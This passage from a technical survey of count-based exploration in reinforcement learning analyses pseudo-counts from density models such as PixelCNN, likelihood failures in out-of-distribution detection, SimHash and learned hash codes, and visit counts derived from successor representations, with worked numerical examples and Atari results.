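A density model can also be too coarse, giving every state in a group the same probability. Suppose ten cells form such a group and the agent has spent 50 of its 100 steps in them. The model splits the group's frequency evenly, so each cell has a probability of 0.05, and one more visit to any of them raises it to about 0.0505. The formula then gives each cell a pseudo-count of 96, whereas a reasonable value might be 5, the cell's share of the visits, or 50, if experience anywhere in the group is equally informative.

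*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* derives the general result. For a group of $g$ states with $N_G$ visits between them in $n$ steps, each state's pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = N_G\left(1 + \frac{(g-1)(N_G+1)}{g\,(n-N_G)}\right)$$

which is always more than the whole group's count. If the agent had spent 90 steps in the group instead of 50, each of the ten cells would have a pseudo-count of 827 after only 100 steps.

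The error comes from assuming that one sighting adds one to both the state's count and the total. In a grouped model, a sighting adds one to the count of each of the ten cells, so the total rises by ten. Each cell's share therefore rises very little, and the formula converts a small rise into a large count.

The paper's correction puts $\hat n + g$ in place of $\hat n + 1$. Since the group size $g$ is unknown, the correction needs a third equation, which comes from training on the state a second time. With $\rho''$ for the probability after that second step,

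$$\tilde N = \frac{2\rho\,(\rho''-\rho')}{\rho''(\rho'-\rho) - \rho\,(\rho''-\rho')}$$

For the ten cells this gives exactly 50. It requires another training step at every time step, and it is sensitive to small errors because the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the second rise in probability is 1% too large, the answer becomes 67. A density model that learns by counting can be accurate enough, but a neural network may not be.

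The overcount matters only when experience is concentrated in a few groups. If no group has more than a tenth of the total count, the overcount is at most 22%, and if none has more than a hundredth, it is at most 2%. The paper constructs a case where the overcount does harm. In every state the agent can go left for a certain reward of 0.001, or right for a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100, which is worth ten times as much on average. The density model pools all the starting states, so each action accounts for about half of the experience and its pseudo-count is nearly double its real count. The bonus for going right can therefore fade before the agent has ever received the reward of 100.

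A test with nine connected rooms shows a different drawback of coarse groups. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right, and its density model gives all the cells of a room the same probability. The bonus can draw the agent towards a new room, but it is the same everywhere inside a room, so it doesn't help the agent find the door. Without enough random actions, the agent sometimes failed completely, while an agent with exact counts mostly succeeded. The corrected formula made no noticeable difference here, so the overcount did not cause the failures. The agent with coarse counts did collect more reward in the first 10,000 steps, and it tolerated a wider range of $\beta$.

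### A model that forgets

Neural networks often train with a constant learning rate, so their steps do not shrink as data accumulate. The simplest model with this property moves each probability a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 1 when the state occurs and towards 0 when it does not. One more visit gives $\rho' = \rho + \alpha(1-\rho)$, and the pseudo-count simplifies to

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

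The pseudo-count does not depend on the total number of steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a state that occurs in 1% of steps settles at a pseudo-count of about 10. It is still about 10 after a million steps, when the agent has visited the state 10,000 times. In effect, the pseudo-count reflects only the last thousand or so steps. When the visits stop, it falls by 0.1% per step and halves every 693 steps, so after 5,000 steps without a visit it is about 0.07.

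This error makes known states look new. After 10,000 visits, the bonus is 32 times what it should be, and it grows again whenever the agent stays away, so the agent always has a reason to return to states it has already explored. In offline learning, a model trained on shuffled records produces counts that depend only on how common each state is. Ten thousand records and ten million would produce the same penalty, although the larger dataset cuts the typical error of an average by a factor of 32. If the records are not shuffled, those at the start of the file hardly affect the counts. A smaller $\alpha$ extends the memory but makes the model slower to learn new states.

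### PixelCNN and the failed training step

The context-tree model in the previous section avoids this problem because it learns by counting. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced it with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, row by row. PixelCNN can learn patterns extending well beyond four neighbouring pixels, so false independence should affect it less. It also shares what it learns between positions on the screen.

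Pseudo-counts and neural networks have conflicting training requirements. The theory behind pseudo-counts requires a learning-positive model whose steps shrink as $1/n$ and which trains exactly once on each state, in the order the agent meets them. Neural networks learn best from random batches of varied experience, which stop them from forgetting older data, and they need a learning-rate schedule that suits the optimiser. The network must also be small, because it has to run and train at every step.

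Ostrovski and colleagues fully met some of these demands. They shrank the network from 15 processing blocks with 128 feature maps each to two blocks with 16 each. They trained it on frames in their original order after finding, on a sequence from Freeway, that it learned about as well this way as from shuffled frames. Training in order also saves computation, because the update used to measure the prediction gain also trains the model and doesn't have to be undone.

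The learning rate was harder to reconcile. In a trial on a million frames from an agent acting at random, the lowest loss came from a constant rate of 0.001 or from one that fell as $1/\sqrt n$. Ostrovski and colleagues chose the constant rate because it was less sensitive to its starting value. Under a constant rate, the prediction gain never dies away, so they shrank it by hand:

$$\hat N_n = \left(\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\max(\mathrm{PG}_n, 0)\right) - 1\right)^{-1}$$

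Here $n$ is the number of updates so far and $c$ is 0.1. They picked $1/\sqrt n$ because it gave the best results on hard games, though the theory doesn't require it. If the gain for a familiar state levels off, its pseudo-count grows only as $\sqrt n$. In that case, between 10,000 and a million updates, the real count rises a hundredfold and the pseudo-count tenfold.

The same factor makes new states look familiar late in training. Suppose one update multiplies the probability of a new frame by 2.7, a gain of 1 nat. The pseudo-count would be 0.58 without the factor, but after a million updates the factor is 0.0001 and the pseudo-count is 10,000. Even an extreme gain would leave the pseudo-count above one at that point. A frame of 1,764 pixels in eight shades has a probability of $8^{-1764}$ under a uniform guess. Going from that guess to certainty in a single update would gain 3,668 nats,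 and the pseudo-count would still be 2.3.

This factor is tolerable in an exploration bonus because it is the same for all states at any given time, so it preserves their order and only shrinks the bonus over time. The bonus for a room discovered after a million updates is about a tenth of what it would have been after a hundred. But a penalty depends on the actual size of the count, and the factor would be disastrous there because an action with no data could appear to have 10,000 examples. A penalty computed from a fixed dataset should therefore omit the factor.

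The maximum in the formula replaces negative gains with zero, which makes the pseudo-count infinite and the bonus zero. This hardly matters when the gain is close to zero, because after 10,000 updates a gain of 0.01 nats already gives a pseudo-count of 100,000. It matters more when an update on a strange frame overshoots badly and lowers the frame's log-probability by 5 nats. A large change in either direction is a sign that the model has not learned the frame, but clipping treats the frame as completely familiar. An exploring agent loses one bonus and may get it on the next visit. An offline agent that computed its penalty this way would apply no penalty to the kind of input its model handles worst, and would have no later visit to correct the mistake.

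A large $c$ also causes problems, because Ostrovski and colleagues cap the total reward at 1. With $c = 10$, after 10,000 updates, any gain above about 7 nats produces the maximum bonus, so the agent gets the same reward for a mildly unusual frame as for an entirely new room. They saw faster exploration and higher peak scores with larger values of $c$, but less stable learning.

They also found a use for the gain that never vanishes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of many rooms with very few rewards, the agent kept receiving small bonuses for large changes of scene, such as entering another room. These bonuses acted as milestones, and the agent learned to return to them. They were helpful as rewards even though the counts they implied were plainly wrong, since the agent had been through those doors many times. The PixelCNN agent also outscored one with the context-tree model on most Atari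 games. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the counts are accurate.

### When the unfamiliar image is more likely

All the errors so far concern how a model's probability changes, but in image models the probabilities themselves can also be misleading. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. One of the models, Glow, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs it had not trained on and 2.39 on the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house numbers were more likely under Glow even though they were unlike anything in its training data. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

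Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN and with variational autoencoders, another family of image models. The pattern was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. An agent that used likelihood to measure familiarity would overestimate how familiar simple new scenes were, so it would neither seek them out nor treat them with caution.

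One explanation is that some images are easier to predict. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the average log-likelihood of a dataset is minus the sum of two terms, the mismatch between the data and the model and the entropy of the data, which measures their variety. House numbers probably have much lower entropy than photographs of animals and vehicles, and this difference can outweigh a larger mismatch even if the model describes its training data perfectly.

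High-dimensional geometry also contributes to these errors. In a bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away, so a sample at the exact centre would be extraordinary. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a simple bell-shaped model fails in the same way as neural networks. They measured how often a test ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, likelihood scored 0.02 under the simple model and 0.16 under a version of PixelCNN. A test for leftover patterns in the same PixelCNN's prediction errors scored 0.83, so the network contains the information needed to tell the two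 sets apart, but likelihood is a poor way to extract it.

The most general objection, made by Le Lan and Dinh (2021) in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, is that a density is probability per unit of space, so it depends on how the space is measured. If a robot on a one-metre track spends 90% of its time in the left half and 10% in the right, the densities are 1.8 and 0.2, and the right half correctly looks less familiar. If we relabel positions so that the left half takes up 99% of the scale and the right half 1%, the densities become 0.91 and 10. The robot's behaviour hasn't changed and the density model is perfect in both cases, but the rarely visited half now looks eleven times as familiar as the other.

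Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. They conclude that using density to find anomalies relies on an unstated assumption that the chosen representation is the right one. Even ordinary changes of coordinates can have large effects. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates, which shifted the likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. For comparison, the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers was 1.08 bits per dimension.

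### How much of this affects prediction gain?

Prediction gain compares a state's density before and after training on it, and the relabelling multiplies both densities by the same number. If one more visit to the right half of the track raises its density from 0.2 to 0.21, the relabelled density rises from 10 to 10.5, so the ratio is 1.05 in both cases. Le Lan and Dinh mention the exploration measure of Bellemare and colleagues as one that does not depend on the representation.

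That holds for prediction gain but not for the full pseudo-count formula, which contains the factor $1-\rho'$. This factor can be negative in continuous states because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The formula gives 15.8 visits on the original track and −190 on the relabelled one. The approximation $1/(e^{\mathrm{PG}}-1)$ gives 20 on both, so it is the safer choice for continuous states. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether pseudo-counts from densities are the right notion of a count for such states.

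Atari frames are discrete, so their probabilities don't depend on a choice of units. The counts still depend on how the frames are represented, because preprocessing shrinks each screen to 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades. Screens that become identical after this step share one count, and comparing probabilities cannot separate them.

The argument about entropy only partly applies to prediction gain. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the test images cancels, on average, in the ratio between the likelihoods of two models. Prediction gain is also a ratio, but their proof does not cover it, because the model in its numerator has just trained on the image under test and so differs from image to image. There is still good reason to expect an improvement. Whatever the model already predicts well, such as a plain background, has nearly the same probability before and after the update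 and adds almost nothing to the gain. An image with a high likelihood can also still have a large gain, since even at 2.39 bits per dimension, an image of a house number takes about 7,300 bits to encode.

Whether unfamiliar images really do produce larger gains is an empirical question. For a small step of plain gradient training with learning rate $\eta$, the answer depends on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$:

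$$\mathrm{PG} \approx \eta\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \rho \rVert^2$$

Dauncey and colleagues studied this gradient as a way to detect unfamiliar images. They proved that it does not change when the data are relabelled and found that it is generally larger for unfamiliar images. They also found a flaw that directly affects prediction gain. The size of the gradient differs between layers of the network by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the sum and can hide the signal from layers that better distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. PixelCNN's optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which should reduce the imbalance, but it is unclear by how much.

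Their own detector avoids the imbalance by scoring each layer separately against its normal range. On single images, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it ranked house numbers as stranger than familiar images 87% of the time, but did so for photographs of celebrities' faces only 52% of the time. With a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, the figure for house numbers was 56%. These results are weak evidence of how prediction gain would perform on the same images, because the detector counts both unusually small and unusually large gradients as strange, while prediction gain treats a small gradient as a sign of familiarity.

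## How does hashing make high-dimensional states countable?

A hash function turns a large input into a short code. If similar states usually get the same code, the agent can keep a table of counts with one row per code instead of one per state. The table needs no training, so it avoids the density model's problems with learning rates and failed updates. The drawback is that the usefulness of the counts depends on the hash function, which alone determines which states share a row.

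### Signs of random projections

Tang and colleagues mainly used SimHash, which keeps only the signs of random projections. Before training starts, they fill a matrix $A$ of $k$ rows with random draws from a standard normal distribution. A preprocessing function $g$ turns each state into a vector of $D$ numbers, and the code is

$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}(A\,g(s))$$

where sgn replaces each of the $k$ results with +1 or −1. The agent looks up the code, adds one to its count $n$, and adds $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ to the reward. On Atari it does this in batches of 100,000 steps and updates all the counts before it computes any bonus. A code that first appears 100 times in one batch therefore earns $\beta/10$ each time, and never the full $\beta$.

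Suppose $k$ is 3 and the rows of $A$ are (0.5, −1.2), (−0.3, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.4). The state (3, 1) has projections 0.3, −0.1 and 3.7, so its code is (+, −, +). The nearby state (3.1, 1) gets the same code, and the distant state (1, 3) gets (−, +, +). The state (3, 1.2) is also close to (3, 1), but it gets (+, +, +) because the second projection changes sign between them.

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, showed how the chance of a shared bit depends on the angle $\theta$ between two vectors. Each row of $A$ defines a flat boundary through the origin, and the bit records which side of it a vector is on. In the plane that contains both vectors, the boundary is a line through the origin, and all its orientations are equally likely. Rotating the line through half a turn, or $\pi$ radians, covers every orientation, and the line separates the two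 vectors in a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of them. One bit therefore agrees with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. The rows are independent, so

$$\Pr[\phi(s)=\phi(s')] = \left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^k$$

If two states are 10 degrees apart, any given bit of their hash codes has a 94% chance of matching. The chance that the whole code matches is 16% for the 32-bit codes Tang and colleagues used for control tasks, and about 4 in 10 million for the 256-bit codes they used on raw Atari pixels. Two states have an even chance of sharing a code when they are 3.9 degrees apart with 32 bits, or half a degree apart with 256.

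A past visit to a state 10 degrees away adds 0.16, averaged over all possible matrices, to a count that uses 32-bit codes. But the agent draws its matrix only once, so each past visit adds either one or nothing. The count for each row is exact, so ten states that share a row and have 50 visits between them each get a count of 50, whereas the density-model formula in the previous section gave 96. An unvisited state also gets 50 if its code falls in that row.

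SimHash ignores a vector's length, because doubling every entry doubles every projection without changing its sign. In the four-by-four grid, if $g$ is just the column and row numbers, the start is (1, 1) and the top-right corner is (4, 4). These vectors point in the same direction, so they share a code however many bits it has. Every episode's first step therefore also raises the rewarding corner's count. Adding a constant third entry of 1 puts the two vectors 25 degrees apart, and the chance that they share a 32-bit code falls below 1%. Ignoring length can also be useful, since the code stays the same when a lamp dims every pixel by the same proportion, provided black is zero.

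### Learning the code

The angle between two raw images is a poor measure of how similar the game states are, so Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its narrowest layer has 256 sigmoid units, each with an output between 0 and 1. Rounding these outputs gives a 256-bit code.

Training on reconstruction alone does not make the rounded code informative. If a unit outputs 0.6 for one frame and 0.7 for another, the rest of the network can use the difference to reconstruct both frames, but both values round to 1. Rounding inside the network would prevent it from relying on such differences, but gradients cannot pass through a rounding step.

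Tang and colleagues instead add random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to each output during training. The 0.6 can then become anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and the 0.7 anything from 0.4 to 1.0, so the network can no longer reliably distinguish them. Two outputs remain distinguishable under any noise only if they are at least 0.6 apart, which puts one below 0.5 and the other above it, so they round to different bits. The same argument works for any noise range wider than ±0.25.

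Some units may contribute nothing to the reconstruction, and their outputs can stay near 0.5, where a tiny change in the network flips the bit. To discourage this, the loss includes an extra term proportional to $\min(b^2, (1-b)^2)$ for each output $b$. The minimum is 0.25 at $b = 0.5$ and zero at 0 or 1, so an unused unit settles on 0 or 1.

The code must be long enough to reconstruct frames, but a long code gives too many frames different codes. A second SimHash projection therefore shortens the code from 256 bits to 64, and the agent counts the shorter codes.

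The autoencoder keeps training while the agent explores, which can corrupt the counts. If a frame's code has 10,000 visits, its bonus is $\beta/100$. If an update then changes the code, the agent looks up an empty row and the bonus jumps to $\beta$. The 10,000 visits stay in the old row, so any state that later gets the old code looks familiar. The table stores only codes, so the agent cannot recount the visits unless it has also kept the frames.

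Tang and colleagues suggest training the autoencoder more slowly or making the code much shorter. Shortening it to 64 bits gives little protection by itself. If half of the 256 bits are 1 and a single bit flips, the vector turns by about 5 degrees, and the 64-bit code stays the same only 16% of the time, compared with 63% for a 16-bit code. Stable hashing therefore depends largely on the 256-bit code not changing. The extra loss term helps with this, as does the sigmoid, whose gradients are very small when its output is near 0 or 1.

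Even a fixed network can assign different codes to nearly identical images. In *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Chen and Pan (2017) trained one network to predict Atari frames and an autoencoder to hash them. The predictions were almost indistinguishable from the real frames, but in all five games the two codes differed by more than one bit on average, so a predicted frame usually led to the wrong row of the count table. They fixed this with a second training phase that pulled the features of predicted and real frames together. Both networks were trained in advance on frames from an agent that had already learned the game, and an agent that still needs to explore doesn't have such data. Offline learning avoids this difficulty because its dataset exists before counting begins.

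### Storing the counts

A table with a row for every code can grow very large. Tang and colleagues saved time and memory with a count-min sketch, which replaces the table with several arrays of fixed size. They treat the code as a whole number, divide it by the length of each array, and use the remainder as a position in that array. Each visit adds one at these positions, and the smallest number stored there is the estimated count.

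Suppose a sketch uses two arrays of lengths 5 and 7. Code 17 has remainders 2 and 3, and code 5 has remainders 0 and 5. After three visits to code 17 and two to code 5, the agent looks up code 12, which has never occurred. Its remainders are 2 and 5, where the arrays hold 3 and 2, so the estimate is the smaller value, 2. A sketch can over-count but never under-count, because each position holds all the visits to a code plus any visits to other codes that share the position.

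After $N$ different codes have been stored in $l$ arrays of length about $p$, the chance that a new code appears to have been visited already is roughly $(1-e^{-N/p})^l$. Tang and colleagues used six arrays with prime lengths just under a million. For these arrays, the chance is below one in a million after 100,000 different codes, 6% after a million, and almost 100% after ten million. On the game Frostbite, arrays 15 times longer produced nearly the same average bonus, so over-counting did little harm there. An ordinary dictionary took 2.7 times as much computation.

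### Results on control tasks and Atari

Tang and colleagues tested hashing on four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, and in another, a two-legged cheetah earns a reward only after moving five units forward. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that learns from its latest batch of experience and then discards it. TRPO failed on all four tasks when it explored only through random noise, but reached the goal in all of them with SimHash counts. Compared with VIME, a method that rewards information gain about how the environment works, TRPO with SimHash did similarly on the car task, worse on the cheetah task and better on a task in which a swimming robot gathers objects.

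#Exploration compared three hashes on Atari. One applied SimHash to raw pixels, another used the autoencoder, and the third used a hand-designed summary called BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots). BASS divides the screen into squares of 20 by 20 pixels, averages each colour within a square and rounds the average to one of 20 levels. If an object of 80 pixels with brightness 200 is in an otherwise black square, the average is 40, which falls in level 3. The level stays at 3 while the object moves within the square and drops to 1 when half of the object has left. BASS therefore records roughly where objects are and ignores small movements.

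The table gives average scores after 50 million steps. The last column shows scores for the density-model pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm.

| Game | No bonus | Raw pixels | BASS | Autoencoder | Density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 | 1,450 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 | – |
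| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 | 3,439 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 | – |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 | 369 |

Agents made some progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* only with preprocessing, but no hash scored best on every game. BASS did best on three games, but on Solaris it scored less than half as much as the no-bonus baseline. Each average comes from only three to five runs, so small gaps, such as those on Gravitar between the baseline, raw pixels and the autoencoder, mean little.

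The gap between 238 and 3,439 in *Montezuma's Revenge* is not a fair comparison of hashing with density models, because the agents also used different learning algorithms. The density-model agent used double DQN, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, an advantage when rewards are very rare. When Bellemare and colleagues gave the same bonus to an algorithm that discards old experience, it scored 142, below the BASS agent's 238. The policy's input also affected the score, which rose to 2,500 when Tang and colleagues kept the BASS hash but let the policy read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen.

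Later researchers have used SimHash counts without adding a bonus to the reward. *VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) uses them to help decide when an Atari agent should take a random action. *ETGL-DDPG* (Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) searches stored experience for a route to a rarely visited code. The search assumes that an action has the same effect in every state with the same code, so a collision between dissimilar states can produce a route that doesn't exist. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses SimHash to divide continuous states for an agent that learns a model of its environment, and reports fast, stable learning without a hand-made grid.

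### Which differences should count?

A hash of raw pixels gives equal weight to all changes of the same size on the screen. Suppose a ten-pixel object moves to a new place in a 52-by-52 frame, and each of the 20 affected pixels changes by about as much as a typical pixel's value. The frame's vector turns by about 5 degrees, and the chance that its 256-bit code stays the same is below one in a thousand. The chance is the same whether the object is the player or a distant enemy, so the agent can collect bonuses by watching an enemy move.

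Tang and colleagues saw this happen in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They built a hash by hand from the game's memory, using the room number, the player's position and a few other facts such as the state of the doors. With this hash, the agent's average score was 5,661 after 1,000 training iterations, twice the number of iterations used for the table. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672, because the agent stayed to watch the enemies instead of looking for new rooms. The policy needs enemy positions to keep the agent alive, but including them in the count was harmful. Replacing them in the hash with random numbers raised the average to 3,112.

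The opposite failure occurs when the vectors leave out the differences that matter. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied SimHash to embeddings (numerical summaries) of a language model's written reasoning. Most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use for exploration. Dai and colleagues say this happened because the embeddings did not distinguish between lines of reasoning. Two embeddings only one degree apart share a 32-bit code 84% of the time. A longer code would separate them more often, but it cannot recover differences that the embeddings leave out.

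### How fine should the cells be?

Tang and colleagues varied the length of the raw-pixel code and adjusted $\beta$ to keep the average bonus about the same. On Frostbite, the score rose from 3,326 with 16 bits to 4,683 with 256, then fell to 1,117 with 512, below the 2,869 that the agent scored with no bonus. They attribute the fall to codes that register trivial image details, so that every state looks new. But on Venture, 512 bits gave the best score, 306, and 16 bits gave 0. A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, too few to separate states that differ in important ways.

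The best $\beta$ depends on the length of the code, since longer codes have lower counts and therefore larger bonuses. In a version of Frostbite where the agent reads the console's memory, 256 bits and a $\beta$ of 0.2 gave an average score of 7,849 over 30 runs, compared with 397 with no bonus. Raising $\beta$ to 1.6 reduced the score to 374. Counting state-action pairs gave no consistent advantage over counting states, possibly because the policy is random enough to try most actions in a new state.

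Counting neighbours within a fixed distance is another way to set the resolution, and it avoids the boundary that separated (3, 1) from (3, 1.2). *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) stores a count with every state in the agent's memory of past experience. A new state's count is one plus the number of stored states within a radius $\rho$, and the count of each of those neighbours increases by one. Looking up a stored count then takes almost no computation, but adding a state requires comparing it with the whole memory. The agent uses the counts to choose goals that are rarely visited and within reach.

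Distance depends on units, so Yang and colleagues first divide each feature by a measure of its spread. This scale must stay fixed for much the same reason that a learned code must. For example, with $\rho = 0.1$, two stored states at 0 and 1 are initially too far apart to be neighbours. A new state at 100 stretches the scale so much that the first two should now be included in each other's counts, but both counts stay at one because neither state is near the new one. Yang and colleagues freeze the scale once it has settled and then rebuild every count, which is possible because the memory holds the states themselves.

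The right radius also depends on the number of dimensions $M$, because the volume within it is proportional to $\rho^M$. Halving the radius divides the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. If the radius is too small, nearly every state has a count of one. If it is too large, most of the states in memory fall within the radius of every state. In both cases the counts are almost equal, so they cannot guide exploration.

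Yang and colleagues tested several radii and found only the first of these failures. In tasks with few dimensions, any radius from 0.1 to 0.5 worked about equally well, and with most radii the agent explored nearly as widely as one using true counts from a fine grid. In a lunar-landing task with eight dimensions, exploration improved with every increase in the radius, and only the largest, 0.5, was adequate. They conclude that counts of any kind are ineffective for images, where almost every state is unique. The raw-pixel hash's score of 4,683 on Frostbite is evidence against such a broad claim, though at 512 bits the hash failed in the way they describe.

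## How can successor features count visits without a counter?

Density models and hash tables exist only to supply a count. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, obtained one from a prediction that an agent can learn alongside its values. The successor representation holds, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under the current policy:

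$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s'\} \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and an agent moves from A to B to C and then stays at C forever. Starting from A, the expected discounted visits are 1 to A, 0.95 to B and 18.05 to C, which add up to 20. Every row has this same sum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step, so each step adds its full discount to one entry.

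### A prediction that starts too low

The agent learns these numbers by temporal-difference learning, which moves a prediction a small step towards what the agent has just observed plus its own prediction from the next state. After each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, it updates its estimate for every state $j$ with step size $\eta$:

$$\hat\Psi(s,j) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat\Psi(s,j) + \eta\left(\mathbb{1}\{s=j\} + \gamma\hat\Psi(s',j)\right)$$

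No entry is ever negative, so the sum of a row is also its $\ell_1$ norm. Adding the updates over all $j$ gives

$$\|\hat\Psi(s)\| \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\|\hat\Psi(s)\| + \eta\left(1 + \gamma\|\hat\Psi(s')\|\right)$$

An agent would learn values in the same way if every step gave a reward of 1. If the table is initialized to zero, each norm starts at 0 and rises towards 20 as the agent updates that state. A low norm therefore indicates few visits, and Machado and colleagues use $\beta/\|\hat\Psi(s)\|$ as the exploration bonus.

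The simplest case is a state that only loops to itself. With $\eta = 0.1$, its norm is 0.1 after one visit, 0.98 after ten, 7.9 after a hundred and 19.9 after a thousand. The norm barely changes after that, so the bonus is almost the same after ten thousand visits as after a thousand.

The remaining shortfall, as a fraction of the limit, is $D(s) = 1-(1-\gamma)\|\hat\Psi(s)\|$. It starts at 1 and follows the rule

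$$D(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,D(s) + \eta\gamma\, D(s')$$

*DORA The Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) had already used this rule for exploration. It trains a second set of action values, called E-values, on a copy of the task with no rewards, starting them at 1. Their true values are all zero, so an E-value is above zero only because of missing experience. If $\gamma$ is zero, an E-value after $n$ visits is exactly $(1-\eta)^n$, and its logarithm to the base $1-\eta$ is $n$.

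### What the theorem establishes

Estimates from temporal-difference learning are hard to analyse before they converge, so Machado and colleagues prove their theorem for a simpler relative, the substochastic successor representation. It uses the observed frequencies of next states but divides by $n(s)+1$ instead of $n(s)$:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)+1}, \qquad \tilde\Psi = (I - \gamma\tilde P)^{-1}$$

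Here $n(s,s')$ is the number of observed moves from $s$ to $s'$. The extra 1 acts as a phantom move that leads nowhere. After one visit it takes half of the probability, and after 99 visits it takes 1%. The row sums are therefore too low at first and approach $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the counts grow. Rearranged so that the norm stands alone in the middle, the theorem is

$$1 + \frac{\gamma\,n(s)}{n(s)+1} \;\le\; \|\tilde\Psi(s)\| \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\gamma\,n(s)}{n(s)+1} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

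The proof splits the norm into three parts. The current step contributes 1, and the next step contributes $\gamma n(s)/(n(s)+1)$, which depends on the visit count $n(s)$. All later steps together contribute between 0 and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$.

At $\gamma = 0.95$, that last part leaves a slack of 18.05, while the count term $\gamma n(s)/(n(s)+1)$ is always below 1. Under the theorem, the norm can be anywhere from 1.86 to 19.91 after ten visits, and from 1.94 to 19.99 after a hundred. A norm between 1.95 and 19.05 is consistent with every count, so the bound alone does not identify the count. Whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the slack is larger than the count term for every count.

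The norm can still be informative where the bound is not. For the state that only loops to itself, the substochastic norm is

$$\|\tilde\Psi(s)\| = \frac{n+1}{1+n(1-\gamma)}$$

which is 1.90 after one visit, 7.33 after ten and 16.83 after a hundred. Each count has its own norm, so the count can be recovered exactly. The reciprocal, which serves as the bonus, equals $0.05 + 0.95/(n+1)$. Apart from the constant, it shrinks as $1/n$, the rate that Kolter and Ng showed to be too fast for a guarantee of near-optimal learning. In a six-state test with ordinary temporal-difference learning, Machado and colleagues found that the norm grew at a rate between $\sqrt n$ and $n$.

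### Familiar states with unfamiliar successors

In general, a state's norm also depends on how well the agent knows the states that follow:

$$\|\tilde\Psi(s)\| = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{n(s)}{n(s)+1}\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s)\,\|\tilde\Psi(s')\|$$

where $\hat P$ is the ordinary observed frequency. Consider a hall with a hundred doors. The agent has left the hall a hundred times, through a different door each time, and has come straight back from each room. The norm of the hall is only 3.5, about the same as that of a self-looping state with three visits. The error can also go the other way. If the agent has visited a state once and it led to the self-looping state with a norm of 16.83, its own norm is 9.0, which corresponds to about 15 visits.

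Choshen and colleagues regard this dependence as an advantage, because an action is worth exploring if it leads somewhere unfamiliar. In a bridge-crossing task, they compared real visit counts and their generalised counts with the remaining error in the agent's action values. Actions with the same number of real visits had different errors, whereas the generalised count predicted the error about equally well for all actions. This is good evidence for using the generalised count to measure uncertainty about values, though it comes from a single small task. When the norm is used as a reward bonus, however, the novelty of later states is counted twice, because ordinary value learning also passes their bonuses back to earlier states.

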